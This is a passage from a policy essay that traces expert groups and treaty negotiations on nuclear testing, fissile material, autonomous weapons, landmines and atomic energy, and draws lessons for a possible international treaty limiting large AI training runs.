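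The Conference of Experts had not discussed deliberate evasion. The theory outraged Soviet negotiators, who asked why a country that wanted an agreement would spend money on finding ways around it. But someone has to look for ways to evade a treaty before countries rely on it, as MIRI's researchers did with small, scattered clusters of chips.

In late 1959 a technical working group met in Geneva to examine the new data. The Soviet members conceded that Latter's theory was valid but said that nobody had shown it would work in practice. The British presented results from small TNT tests that seemed to support it. The experts could not agree on a joint statement, so they attached separate Soviet, British and American views to a report of their proceedings. Scientists from the same countries had reached agreement in the summer of 1958 with much less evidence.

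### The dispute over inspections

The more events the network failed to identify, the more inspections the West wanted. The Soviet Union argued that the number was a political choice, and it resisted any rule that would trigger inspections automatically. In 1960 the Americans accepted the idea of a yearly quota. The two sides then spent three years bargaining over its size:

| Date | Western position on inspections in the Soviet Union | Soviet position |
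|---|---|---|
| August 1958 | Every suspicious unidentified event | Case by case, with a veto |
| Early 1960 | About 20 a year | No quota |
| March 1961 | 20 a year | 3 a year |
| August 1962 | Fewer than the 12 to 20 previously proposed | None |
| Winter of 1962–63 | 8 to 10 a year | 2 to 3 a year |

The gap narrowed most after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. By then, American estimates of the number of shallow Soviet earthquakes had also improved. According to Richards and Zavales, earlier estimates relied on records from 1932 and 1936, and better data lowered the estimate for earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from 100 a year to about 40.

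Negotiators also discussed sealed automatic recording stations, or "black boxes", inside each country. The American side thought seven in the Soviet Union might be enough, but the Soviet Union would accept only three. Private talks ended on 31 January 1963 without agreement on the stations or the inspections.

Experts could estimate how many suspicious events would occur in a year and offer a view on how many inspections would deter cheating. But the seismic data could not determine whether the right number of inspections was three or eight, because that depended on how much risk of cheating one government would accept and how much access the other would allow. Seismologists could therefore do little to close the gap between Khrushchev and Kennedy, who were a handful of inspections apart.

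### Why the 1963 treaty left out underground tests

By March 1963 the US Senate seemed unlikely to approve a comprehensive ban even if the two sides agreed on a number. In July Khrushchev announced that he would accept a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. For the first time he did not also ask for a halt to underground tests. The Americans sent Averell Harriman to Moscow with instructions to seek a comprehensive ban but to settle for a partial one. They brought one seismologist, Frank Press, but were told that his Soviet counterparts were away or unavailable.

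The three governments dropped the comprehensive ban within days of starting negotiations on 15 July, and by 25 July they had a text of five short articles. The Limited Test Ban Treaty came into force that October.

The treaty did not mention verification. Each party was expected to rely on "national technical means", the monitoring that a country can do without the other side's cooperation. An American panel had concluded the year before that such monitoring was adequate for the atmosphere and the oceans, but that tests in outer space would be hard to detect. The governments banned tests in space anyway, so they evidently did not require equal confidence in detection everywhere.

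There were also military reasons to leave underground tests out. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff would support ratification only with an extensive programme of underground testing. Over the next three decades, six countries conducted more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week. The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow the development of nuclear weapons.

### How good the 1958 system would have been

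Richards and Zavales later compared the 1958 proposal with networks that seismologists had since built. They conclude that the 170-post system would have monitored the whole world down to about magnitude 3. American officials in 1963 had wanted monitoring down to magnitude 4, which corresponds to a signal ten times larger. The original finding had therefore understated what the system could detect, and the new data that discredited it had made the estimate less accurate.

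Part of the mistake lay in the formula that converted magnitude into yield. In 1960 the United States proposed a treaty that would allow underground tests below magnitude 4.75. American experts were using this relation, where *m* is the magnitude and *Y* the yield in kilotons:

m = 3.9 + (2/3) log₁₀ Y

Solving for *Y* at magnitude 4.75 gives 10^((4.75 − 3.9) × 1.5), or about 19 kilotons. Later measurements gave different relations for different places:

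- For the Nevada test site, m = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ Y, so magnitude 4.75 means about 10 kilotons.
- For the main Soviet test site, m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y, so magnitude 4.75 means only about 2.5 kilotons.

The rock under the Soviet site transmitted seismic waves much better than the rock in Nevada. American experts had applied Nevada's results to Soviet territory and so overestimated how large a bomb the Soviet Union could test below the threshold. Some evidence at the time suggested that their estimate was too high. In March 1960 Soviet engineers set off 660 tons of TNT underground and reported signals like those of a 5-kiloton nuclear test in Nevada. Latter said he did not accept the report because it lacked confirming details.

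Romney's other figures were wrong in the same direction. He had said there were about 20,000 earthquakes a year of magnitude 4 or more, but seismologists now count about 7,500. By the early 1970s, they also knew that the number of Soviet and Chinese earthquakes resembling a 5-kiloton explosion was close to zero, not 100 to 500.

The network that the 1958 experts designed would have performed better than they expected, but for a reason they did not know about. The method they relied on, first motion, turned out to be very unreliable because background vibrations often hide the direction of the first movement. Comparing waves that travel through the Earth's interior with waves that spread along its surface did work, because an earthquake produces much stronger surface waves than an explosion with interior waves of the same size. Seismologists established this only in the early 1960s, too late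 to affect the negotiations.

Muffling also proved harder than the theory suggested. The United States planned to test it by setting off a nuclear explosion in a cavity. By 1965 the project had spent more than its estimated cost of $3.2 million without starting to dig, even though it did not have to be kept secret.

The failure did lead to better seismology. On the Berkner panel's advice, the US government raised spending on the field from about $0.7 million a year to many times that amount, and paid for a worldwide network of about 125 standard seismic stations. By the late 1960s seismologists could monitor underground tests as well as American negotiators had wanted in 1963. Even so, the negotiations that produced a comprehensive treaty did not begin for another quarter of a century.

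### The Group of Scientific Experts

Scientists continued to meet occasionally in Geneva, and in 1969 seismologists from ten countries published a study proposing a network of 50 to 100 good stations. After one of the Geneva meetings, in July 1973, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, two young researchers at the Swedish defence research establishment, decided that occasional meetings would not achieve much. They wanted a permanent group with a clear mandate from governments, according to *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025). Rodolfo Console was Italy's expert in the group that resulted.

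The disarmament conference in Geneva created the Group of Scientific Experts on 22 July 1976. It asked the group to specify a monitoring system with a global network of seismic stations, a way to send their data quickly, and centres that would use the data to locate and identify seismic events. The group did not have to say how small an explosion a treaty needed to detect or how many inspections to allow, questions that had divided governments in 1963.

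Experts from 21 member states and six invited countries took part in the early sessions. According to Console's list, the Soviet Union missed the first session but attended later ones. India was there from the start, and a Chinese expert had joined by 1986.

VERTIC describes the group as separate from political negotiations, which let it continue whatever happened elsewhere. Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union held their own test-ban talks from 1977 to 1980, and the group carried on after these ended without a treaty. It still had a formal link to the conference. According to VERTIC, Dahlman thought this link was important because it allowed states to pay for tests and monitoring stations as well as send experts to meetings. The group's mandates were also long, with the third running from 1980 to 1984.

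### Three global trials

The group began with what 1970s technology could handle. At each station, an analyst read the seismogram by eye, measured when the waves arrived and how strong they were, and sent the measurements by telex through the World Meteorological Organization's network. The group called these summaries Level I data. Level II data were the full recordings, or waveforms, which contained far more information and were at first to be sent only on request. Small trials of the communications preceded three global trials.

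The first global trial, in 1984, tested the routine exchange of Level I data, mostly through the same meteorological channels. The second, in 1991, added waveforms, sent over high-speed links including satellites. By then the system was moving 3.1 megabytes a day. Experimental data centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia, analysed the results, in line with the group's 1987 proposal for several international centres.

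The group ran its third trial from one centre, in Arlington, with full operation from January 1995 to February 2000. Frode Ringdal, the group's scientific secretary, reported on the first year in *Monitoring a CTBT* (1996), from the Norwegian seismological institute NORSAR. By January 1996, 45 countries were sending data from 42 primary stations, which report continuously, and 85 auxiliary stations, which supply data on request. Console says that more than 50 countries eventually took part.

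The trial showed that one centre could process about ten times as much data as any existing monitoring system and distribute the results on time. In regions with enough stations, it also confirmed theoretical estimates of which events the network would detect and locate. Many countries had helped to make these measurements, which answered part of the old argument about capability.

Ringdal reported several weaknesses too. Station coverage was uneven, and many conclusions therefore came only from selected regions. The network could not yet meet its target of locating events to within 1,000 square kilometres everywhere on land. Some communication links were inadequate, and methods for proving that nobody had altered the data needed more work. Getting countries to join had taken much longer than expected and often required financial or technical help.

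Another limit of the trials was that they recorded mostly natural earthquakes. They could show how well the network handled ordinary signals, but even with more stations they could not have shown how it would perform against a government trying to hide a test.

### A one-off finding and a standing group

When the Hardtack data arrived in 1959, the Conference of Experts had already ended. The United States presented evidence from its own tests and instruments, which the Soviet Union had obvious reasons to distrust. A working group met at the end of that year to resolve the dispute, but negotiations had been running for a year and each side already had a position to defend.

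The later group could change its mind much more easily, because no treaty yet depended on its choices when it moved from telexed numbers to waveforms and from four data centres to one. Its members also had an interest in the data, since their own countries ran the stations and could examine the results. Evaluation was part of the group's work too. Ringdal wrote that earlier trials had taught the group to plan the evaluation before building the system, and that experts who were not running the system should do the evaluation.

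The comparison isn't entirely fair to the 1958 conference. By 1976 seismologists had recorded hundreds of underground tests and could identify them reliably, which explains much of the later group's success. The later group also had an easier task, because it had to design a system but not judge whether the system was good enough. Much of the favourable testimony about the group comes from its own members. Still, a few weeks of study in 1958 could not have produced what the trials did, however good the experts were. A similar programme for compute would need declared data centres to practise on.

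A standing group takes a long time, though. The 1958 conference led to negotiations within ten weeks, but the Group of Scientific Experts had been working for more than 17 years when negotiations on the 1996 treaty began.

### What opened the negotiations in 1994

Neither the 1984 trial nor the 1991 trial led directly to a negotiation. The political situation changed between them. The Soviet Union held its last nuclear test in October 1990 and closed its test site in Kazakhstan in August 1991, after public protests there. The United States has not tested since 1992. *Unfinished Business* (Johnson, 2009), a history of the negotiations, treats the decisions by Russia, France and the United States to suspend testing as part of the background to the Geneva mandate. In the foreword, Patricia Lewis credits the end of the Cold War and says that the scientific group had prepared the ground.

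Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna similarly write in *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban* that the Conference on Disarmament exploited a window of political opportunity. Although Ringdal and Mykkeltveit had worked in the group, they do not claim that it created the opportunity. The group's work may have made governments readier to use the opportunity, but how much it made a treaty more likely is a separate question.

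Once talks began in January 1994, the negotiators drew heavily on the group's work. The treaty's seismic network has 50 primary and 120 auxiliary stations, close to what the group had proposed. Most of the planned primary stations were taking part in the third trial by January 1996, while the talks continued. The Arlington centre later handed its software to the treaty's data centre in Vienna, in a series of releases that ended in 2002. Many of the experts also joined the staff in Vienna or the national delegations that oversee verification.

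The treaty added three networks to the seismic one, to detect sound waves in the oceans, very low-pitched sound in the atmosphere, and radioactive particles and gases in the air. The third trial's design had proved flexible enough to take in data from these technologies. Together the four networks have 337 facilities, about half of them seismic.

Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna point out that member states, not the treaty's technical staff, decide whether a suspicious event was a violation. Governments therefore did not need the experts to agree in advance on every doubtful signal.

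Other disputes had little to do with seismology. France and the United Kingdom did not give up their proposal to allow safety tests until 1995, when the United States and France also committed to a ban with no permitted yield. China and France were still testing that year.

### India's objection and the 44 states

The Geneva talks ended on 9 August 1996 without the consensus that the Conference on Disarmament required, according to IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026). India would not accept the text, even though Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru had called for a halt to nuclear testing as early as 1954 and Indian scientists had taken part in the expert group since 1976.

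The treaty's supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3, with 5 abstentions. Two weeks later President Clinton became the first head of state to sign.

But the negotiators had written another veto into the treaty, which enters into force only after 44 named states, including India, have ratified it. Gungor (2026), in *UN chief says nuclear tests 'shatter trust,' wants global test ban*, describes them as states that possessed nuclear technology at the time of the negotiations. The vote in New York got around India's objection to adopting the text, but the treaty still needed India's ratification.

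The clause made some sense, because a test ban that left out a nuclear-armed state would have been much less useful, and the others might have hesitated to bind themselves. In her foreword to Johnson's book, Lewis writes that states accepted such burdensome provisions because they believed they could not otherwise reach agreement. But the clause also allowed any one of the 44 states to keep the treaty out of force indefinitely.

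### The treaty in 2026

Thirty years later the treaty is still not in force. In July 2026 Tonga became the 179th state to ratify it, and 188 states have signed, according to Persico (2026), in *Tonga ratifies nuclear test ban treaty amid China missile debacle*. That is most of the world, but nine of the 44 required ratifications are missing. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists them:

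- The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified.
- India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed.
- Russia ratified but withdrew its ratification in 2023.

Russia said it wanted the same status as the United States, Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* reports. The remaining ratifications do not look close. Iran said in 2026 that attacks on its nuclear facilities could further delay the test ban treaty's entry into force, according to Mehr News Agency's *Iran slams silence towards US attacks on its nuclear sites*.

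More than 90 per cent of the monitoring system's facilities are ready, although the treaty has not entered into force. In 2006, when the system was only about 60 per cent complete, 20 stations detected North Korea's low-yield first test. The network has detected all five of the country's later tests. Russia hosts 32 of the facilities and completed the last of them in December 2023, shortly after it withdrew its ratification. Robert Floyd, who heads the treaty organisation's preparatory commission, praises Russia's technical work on these stations in *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»*, an interview by Черненко for the Russian newspaper Kommersant.

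Testing has also become rare. Countries have carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945, but fewer than 12 of them in the past three decades. The treaty is probably part of the reason, although several powers had stopped testing before it existed. This restraint is now less secure. In October 2025 President Trump said that the United States would resume testing because Russia and China were testing in secret, which both countries deny.

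The network might not be able to resolve an accusation of that sort. Its primary seismic stations can locate events in Eurasia and North America down to about magnitude 3.25. That magnitude corresponds to about 25 tons of TNT at the old Soviet test site and about 150 tons in Nevada, according to the later yield formulas. These estimates are rough because the formulas come from larger explosions and assume nobody muffled the blast. The treaty bans smaller explosions too, but seismic monitoring alone may miss them.

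On-site inspections are meant to help in such cases. In 2026 about 250 experts from more than 60 countries practised one in Namibia, with some playing the inspectors and others the inspected state. No real inspection can take place until the treaty enters into force.

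## Expert study without treaty negotiations: fissile material and autonomous weapons

The seismologists waited more than 17 years for test-ban negotiations to begin. Experts on fissile material and autonomous weapons have also reached consensus on reports or draft elements, but no sustained negotiations on a binding treaty have followed on either subject. Fissile material is the plutonium and highly enriched uranium in nuclear weapons. Autonomous weapons, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention.

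Both cases test the second premise, that an expert report produces a negotiating mandate. Fissile material is a slightly odd test, since governments agreed on the mandate first and called in the experts almost 20 years later because the negotiations had stalled.

### The Shannon mandate and existing stocks

In 1993 the UN General Assembly called for a verifiable, "non-discriminatory" treaty banning the production of fissile material for nuclear weapons. "Non-discriminatory" meant that the same obligations would apply to every party, including states that already had nuclear weapons. Gerald Shannon, a Canadian ambassador, then led the Conference on Disarmament's consultations with its members about where to negotiate and on what terms. In March 1995 the Conference endorsed his report, which, according to the United Nations, called for a committee with a mandate to negotiate.

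The main dispute was whether a treaty should ban only new production or also cover material that states had already produced. The treaty's name is contentious for the same reason. BASIC's *Unjamming the FM(C)T* (2013) explains that a "cut-off treaty" would stop production, while a "fissile material treaty" would also deal with existing stocks.

Shannon did not resolve whether the treaty should cover stocks. The mandate repeated the Assembly's wording, which mentions only production, but his report allowed negotiators to raise any aspect of the treaty, including its scope. States on both sides could therefore accept the mandate without giving anything up.

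After the committee met briefly in 1998, the Conference did not decide to set up another negotiating body until 2009, and those negotiations never began. Pakistan has been the main objector since then. Its diplomats say that India has larger stocks, and argue that a ban on new production alone would make Pakistan's disadvantage permanent. Under the consensus rule, that objection is enough to prevent negotiations.

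### What two groups of experts agreed

In 2012 the General Assembly tried to make progress without the Conference by asking the Secretary-General to appoint a group of governmental experts from 25 states. The group met for eight weeks in 2014 and 2015, and its report is the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts to make recommendations on possible aspects* (2015). The full title describes these as aspects that "could contribute to but not negotiate" a treaty, so the Assembly had ruled out drafting from the start.

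China, India, Russia and the United States had experts in the group, but Pakistan did not. The group was much less scientific than the seismologists' group. All but three of the 25 states sent people from their foreign ministries or diplomatic missions.

The experts agreed that the treaty should be legally binding and verifiable, and that the Conference on Disarmament should negotiate it under the Shannon mandate. According to a United Nations record of a later debate, they also agreed that the treaty should list what it prohibits instead of what it permits.

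The experts disagreed about existing stocks. Some said that a treaty covering only future production would do little for disarmament and give states too little reason to join. Others replied that including past production went beyond the mandate, would reduce support for the treaty and might be impossible to verify. Some of these opponents preferred to leave past production to voluntary measures or later disarmament talks.

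One proposed compromise was to stop states from increasing the amount of material assigned to weapons, whether or not they had produced it recently. Without such a rule, a state might stop production and still enlarge its arsenal by moving material out of civilian use. But some experts pointed out that nobody could detect an increase without a baseline record of what each state already held, so even this more modest rule raised the question of stocks again. Others thought the ordinary verification system would catch such transfers, or that the idea was too vague to write into a treaty.

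The group could adopt its report unanimously because the report recorded these disagreements without settling them. The report attributes opinions to "most", "many", "some" or "a few" experts, usually without naming their countries. Negotiators can learn from it what the options are and how they affect one another, but governments did not have to choose one.

*The Group of Governmental Experts completed its mandate*, from the Czech nuclear regulator SÚJB, describes the group's work as the most thorough examination of the subject so far. One of SÚJB's directors was a member of the group, but the description is plausible because the experts took briefings from three international verification bodies and examined how the treaty's scope would affect its definitions, inspections and institutions.

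Negotiations did not follow, so in 2016 the Assembly asked for another group, also with experts from 25 countries, to recommend "substantial elements" of a treaty. It met for two weeks in 2017 and two more in 2018 and, like the earlier group, adopted a report by consensus. In Arms Control Today's *Fissile Material Report Points Toward Treaty*, the group's chair, Heidi Hulan of Canada, repeats a description of the report as "two inches from a negotiating text". She thought little was left to do except negotiate.

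Meyer (2018), in *UN high-level fissile material cut-off treaty expert preparatory group report*, was less hopeful and correctly saw "little prospect for progress". The Conference on Disarmament had set up its own working group in 2017 to look for a programme of work with a negotiating mandate, and that did not lead to negotiations either.

### Why further study did not remove the objection

Suppose one state has enough fissile material for 100 bombs and its rival has enough for 150. If both stop production, the rival stays 50 bombs ahead. Experts could estimate both stocks more accurately or design better inspections, but the first state would still be behind. A treaty that reduced the larger stock might satisfy the first state, but would give the rival a reason to object.

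Technical work could have persuaded some governments. One argument against covering old stocks is that inspectors would have to reconstruct decades of production at reactors and enrichment plants. If experts found a reliable way to do this, a state whose only worry was verification might change its mind. Pakistan's objection would remain, because it concerns the military balance that the treaty would preserve.

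A compute treaty could meet the same objection. A ban on training above some threshold would leave states and companies with the models they had already trained, and a government that was behind might see the ban as a way to keep it behind.

A few members of the 2014–15 group noted that some major producers had introduced moratoriums on producing fissile material even without a treaty, and thought that many of the treaty's expected benefits had already been achieved. This may have made the remaining governments less willing to accept the political drawbacks of negotiating.

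### From discussing autonomous weapons to drafting rules

Talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and works by consensus. Its parties have gradually given their experts more to do:

| Period | What the parties asked for |
|---|---|
| From 2014 | Informal meetings to discuss the technology and the questions it raises |
| From 2017 | A formal group of governmental experts to consider whether new rules are needed |
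| 2024–26 | "Elements of an instrument", without deciding whether it would be legally binding |
| 2027–28 | An instrument, with a recommendation on its legal status |

By 2019 the group had agreed on guiding principles. Under these, international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war, applies to autonomous weapons, and humans remain responsible for decisions to use them because accountability can't pass to a machine. States that wanted a treaty and states that thought existing law was enough could both accept these principles.

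The work became more specific in 2024, when the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, introduced a "rolling text" that he updated as the discussions continued. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, describe the 2025 disputes over the text in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*.

One dispute was about the word "lethal". China, Israel, Russia and the United States wanted to keep it because it is in the group's title and mandate. Most states wanted to delete it. They argued that whether a weapon kills depends on how someone uses it, and that the word could exempt weapons that injure people or destroy property. To resolve this, the Red Cross suggested adding text saying that a weapon is still covered if it can be used without killing anyone. Israel and the United States initially supported the idea.

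States also disagreed about which functions make a weapon autonomous. India, Japan and Singapore wanted the description to cover only systems that identify a possible target, select it and attack it. They worried that a broader description would include guided missiles. Most other states thought selecting a target already involved identifying it, and that listing identification separately could narrow the rules too much.

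Bruun and colleagues think that these apparently technical arguments reflected states' interests in how many weapons a future instrument would cover. Definitions in a compute treaty would raise similar suspicions. For example, a government with a large post-training programme would have a reason to argue that post-training should not count as training.

The group made more progress on human control. Most states accepted the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment", which allows the necessary amount of control to vary with the situation. But they disagreed about whether existing law requires such control. Austria, Pakistan and the Red Cross said that existing law already implies it. The United States said that control and judgment help a military comply with the law but are not legal requirements in themselves.

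In September 2025, Brazil said on behalf of 42 parties that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. Their statement did not specify whether the result should be binding. Other states saw no need for a negotiating mandate and wanted the group to keep clarifying how existing law applies. After more than ten years, experts had narrowed the differences over wording, but some governments still did not want new rules.

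Opposition from the United States and Russia became more visible at the group's September 2026 session. Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, reported doubts on the last day that the countries would agree. RBC-Ukraine, a Ukrainian news agency, reported that the two delegations spent about 15 hours amending the draft at a meeting in Geneva and removed a requirement for a human to check AI-identified targets before a strike.

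According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026), the group eventually agreed on elements of a possible instrument but left open whether it would be binding. The agreement was an achievement for a consensus body, but if RBC-Ukraine's account is right, the experts reached it partly by removing one of the stronger safeguards.

### The General Assembly's resolutions

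Supporters of new rules also went to the General Assembly, which adopted resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023, 2024 and 2025. The 2024 resolution led to two days of informal consultations in New York in May 2025, which 96 states attended. Delegates could discuss police use of the weapons and their spread to armed groups, which get less attention in Geneva because the talks there concentrate on the law of war.

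The third resolution passed by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. It called on the convention's parties to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". The United States, which had voted for the 2024 resolution, voted against this one, as did Israel and Russia. China abstained. Bruun and colleagues partly attribute the change in the American vote to the new administration.

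In October 2026, 163 states supported another resolution in the Assembly's disarmament committee, this time calling for negotiations. Opponents were isolated in these votes, but the parties to the weapons convention, not the Assembly, set its mandates.

### The review conference of November 2026

The convention's Seventh Review Conference was due to decide what should follow the expert group's work. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises *Guardian* reporting, describes a proposal from states led by Ireland. Under it, a time-limited group of governmental experts would negotiate for 25 days in 2027 and deliver a draft protocol, a binding addition to the convention, by the end of that year. A group's mandate, rather than the word "experts" in its name, therefore shows whether its members can write a treaty.

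The conference ended on 21 November without adopting that plan. Instead, the parties agreed to "elaborate" an instrument within two years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the group of governmental experts will develop the instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol.

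Delegations deliberately left "negotiate" out of the mandate because some of them refused to accept the word, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The result falls between a discussion mandate and a negotiating mandate. The experts may now write an instrument, but governments have not committed themselves to making it a treaty.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement and said that a binding agreement was still possible. In NPR's *Killer robots* (2026), tired negotiators defend the compromise as better than nothing. The Red Cross regretted that the conference had not agreed a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. All three descriptions are reasonable, because the new mandate is stronger than the last one, but the group will work for two more years and any party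 can still dispute the legal status of the result.

Diplomats blamed Russia most. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, a Romanian summary of the *Guardian*'s reporting, says that Russia used delaying tactics from the first day. American delegates sought a text everyone could accept but would not commit to a binding protocol. More than 100 states wanted new law. Antena 3 lists France and Germany among the states that preferred a non-binding agreement, but Bot Mutiny includes both in a coalition of 50 states that had called for a strict negotiating mandate a month earlier.

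There was also disagreement about timing. RBC-Ukraine reports that the United States had proposed spending five years on agreeing a mandate. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch rejected this, pointing out that states can agree a whole treaty in 15 months. Another expert report would not have created the political will to regulate these weapons, which a European diplomat told the *Guardian* had been missing, or at least had not matched the urgency of the problem.

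### Study as a substitute for negotiation

Some campaigners think that expert talks let governments avoid deciding. Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, complained after the conference that states had agreed to "just talk about the issue, for the 14th year".

A government that opposes a treaty gives up little by joining an expert group. It can say it is taking the problem seriously and, if the group works by consensus, remove language it dislikes. Staying away would invite more criticism and give it less control over the text. If the United States and China joined a compute group, that would therefore be weak evidence that either wanted a treaty.

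Expert study can also slow the governments that do want a treaty. Bruun and colleagues write that the 2024–26 mandate made states cautious in other forums because they were waiting to see what the expert group would produce. They suggest this is why the New York consultations and the 2025 resolution led to no concrete steps. Most states still considered the weapons convention the best place for the talks, and starting a rival process might have weakened the existing one. By November 2026, the governments that wanted a treaty had waited three years for a negotiating mandate and did not get one.

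The counterargument is that expert study keeps a text and trained people ready for when negotiations become possible. The seismologists are the best evidence, since negotiators could use their network design as soon as political conditions allowed. Governments have made the same argument about fissile material. In 2018 the United Nations General Assembly described the 2015 report as "a useful resource for negotiators". If Pakistan and India settled their differences, diplomats would not have to spend the first year working out what the treaty might contain.

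This reply is more convincing for fissile material than for autonomous weapons. The Conference on Disarmament was already deadlocked when the Assembly created the first fissile material group. In the letter presenting the 2015 report, the chair wrote that the Assembly wanted a place for serious discussion because negotiations had not begun. Without the group there would probably have been no discussion, so the study probably did little to delay negotiations. With autonomous weapons, a large majority could have started negotiations elsewhere, and waiting for the experts helped to postpone that choice.

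How long the preparation stays useful also depends on the technology. Most of the 2015 analysis would still help a negotiator because the physics of plutonium has not changed. A text on training compute could become outdated much sooner, and MIRI had to amend its draft treaty within a year. A standing group could keep revising such a text, but a finished report would become less useful the longer it took for a political opening to appear.

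Setting an end date for an expert group doesn't force governments to stop studying and decide, unless they have also agreed in advance how they will make the next decision and whether one state can block it. The autonomous weapons group's mandate expired in 2026, and the parties replaced it with another two-year mandate.

### The landmine treaty

When a consensus forum is stuck, treaty supporters often propose negotiating elsewhere. Bruun and colleagues mention as precedents two bans that states negotiated outside the UN: the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines and the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area.

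States first tried to deal with landmines under the same convention where they now discuss autonomous weapons. A review conference in 1996 tightened the rules on mines but did not ban them. That October, Canada held a meeting in Ottawa for governments that wanted a ban. Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised them by inviting them back to sign a treaty by the end of the following year. Austria prepared a draft. At the final negotiations in Oslo in September 1997, the rules allowed a two-thirds vote if consensus failed.

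At the Oslo talks, the United States asked for exceptions, including one for mines in Korea. In a consensus forum, the other states would have had to grant them or go without a treaty. Because the Oslo talks did not require consensus, they could refuse, and the United States did not sign. In December 1997, 14 months after Axworthy's invitation, 122 states signed the treaty, and it entered into force in March 1999.

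Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and both Koreas also stayed out of the treaty. It was still worth having because a country that clears its minefields protects its own farmers and children, whether or not China joins. The ban also increased the stigma against landmines, and some states outside it restricted their use or export.

But the absence of major military powers eventually weakened the treaty. In 2025 Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania decided to leave because of the threat from Russia, which had never accepted the ban. They had been willing to give up a weapon that Russia kept, but only while they felt reasonably safe.

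### Why leaving the forum would not be enough for compute

A compute treaty without the United States or China would be much less useful than the landmine treaty. Clearing a minefield makes the surrounding villages safer, but a country that trains no frontier models gains almost nothing by promising not to train them. The danger a compute treaty addresses comes from a few very large training runs, and American and Chinese companies are the most able to carry them out. If both countries stayed out, a hundred other governments could ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP without stopping the runs that worried them.

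If only one of the two joined, it would have to restrict its own companies while its main competitor continued. Its government would have the same reason to leave as Finland and Poland did, and probably a stronger one, because it would fear falling further behind every month.

Other states have some leverage. In principle, Taiwan and the Netherlands, where TSMC and ASML are based, could restrict sales to any country that refused to join. But this would not affect chips already installed, and it would give China more reason to finish building its own supply chain. Both governments would also have to resist pressure from the United States, on which they rely for their security. A treaty among willing states might allow them to test inspections or prepare common rules, but it could not replace the participation of the two largest AI powers.

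Changing the forum helps when a treaty can work without the state blocking it. Mine-ban supporters could accept a treaty without the United States because it would still protect people in the countries that joined. This approach is harder for fissile material, since India would have little reason to stop production if Pakistan continued.

For compute, a forum with fewer states might be more useful than one with more willing states. If the United States and China negotiated directly and invited others later, no third country could hold up the talks as Pakistan has done in Geneva. The United States and China would each still have a veto, which experts could not remove.

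## Negotiations that failed after experts reported: atomic energy and biological weapons

Governments began real negotiations on atomic energy in 1946 and on biological weapons in 1995, which governments that want treaties on fissile material and autonomous weapons are still trying to do. In both cases they had expert reports to work from and had given an international body a mandate to draft proposals. Neither effort produced a treaty, so both count against the third premise, that a mandate leads to a treaty.

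### The Acheson–Lilienthal report

At the start of 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. On 24 January the UN General Assembly passed its first resolution, which created a commission to propose how to eliminate atomic weapons and keep atomic energy for peaceful uses. According to Y-12, a nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee, Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson led a committee to develop the American position, and its members included Leslie Groves, the general in charge of the wartime bomb project.

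The committee asked a board of five consultants to do most of the work. David Lilienthal, who ran a government electricity company, chaired the board. Robert Oppenheimer had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, and the other three were business executives. The board met on 23 January, toured the main atomic sites and worked almost full time for more than seven weeks. It could take the goal of international control for granted because the United States had already promised to seek it, according to Atomic Archive's text of *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*.

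In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) rejected relying on inspectors to verify a ban on atomic weapons. A uranium mine or a reactor could be used for power or for bombs, and the only difference might be the owner's intent. If countries ran these facilities themselves, inspectors would have to watch a whole industry for small diversions of material, and their hosts would have reasons to mislead them.

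The board divided atomic work into dangerous and safe activities. Three were dangerous:

- mining uranium and thorium, the raw materials
- producing plutonium or enriched uranium in quantity
- making those materials into weapons

An international Atomic Development Authority would take over the first two, and nobody would do the third. Countries and companies could continue safe activities, such as research with small amounts of material and the medical use of radioactive substances. The authority would also spread its plants among several countries, so that no government could gain a decisive lead by seizing the plants on its territory.

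This made violations much easier to recognise. Any country that ran its own enrichment plant would be breaking the agreement, whatever it claimed the plant was for, so inspectors would have to find the plant but not prove its purpose. The MIRI draft on AI applies the same idea to chips, so a large undeclared cluster would violate that treaty even if it were used to forecast the weather.

Some of the safe activities depended on "denaturing", mixing bomb material with substances that made it harder to use in a weapon. The public questioned denaturing almost at once. Within two weeks of publication, Groves had brought together leading scientists from the bomb project to assess how much safety it offered, according to the US State Department's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). The scientists agreed that no system of control could rely on denaturing alone.

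The board acknowledged that its plan would end the United States' monopoly sooner, because the authority would need American knowledge and eventually some American plants. It called this "only acceleration", since the monopoly would end anyway.

### What Baruch changed

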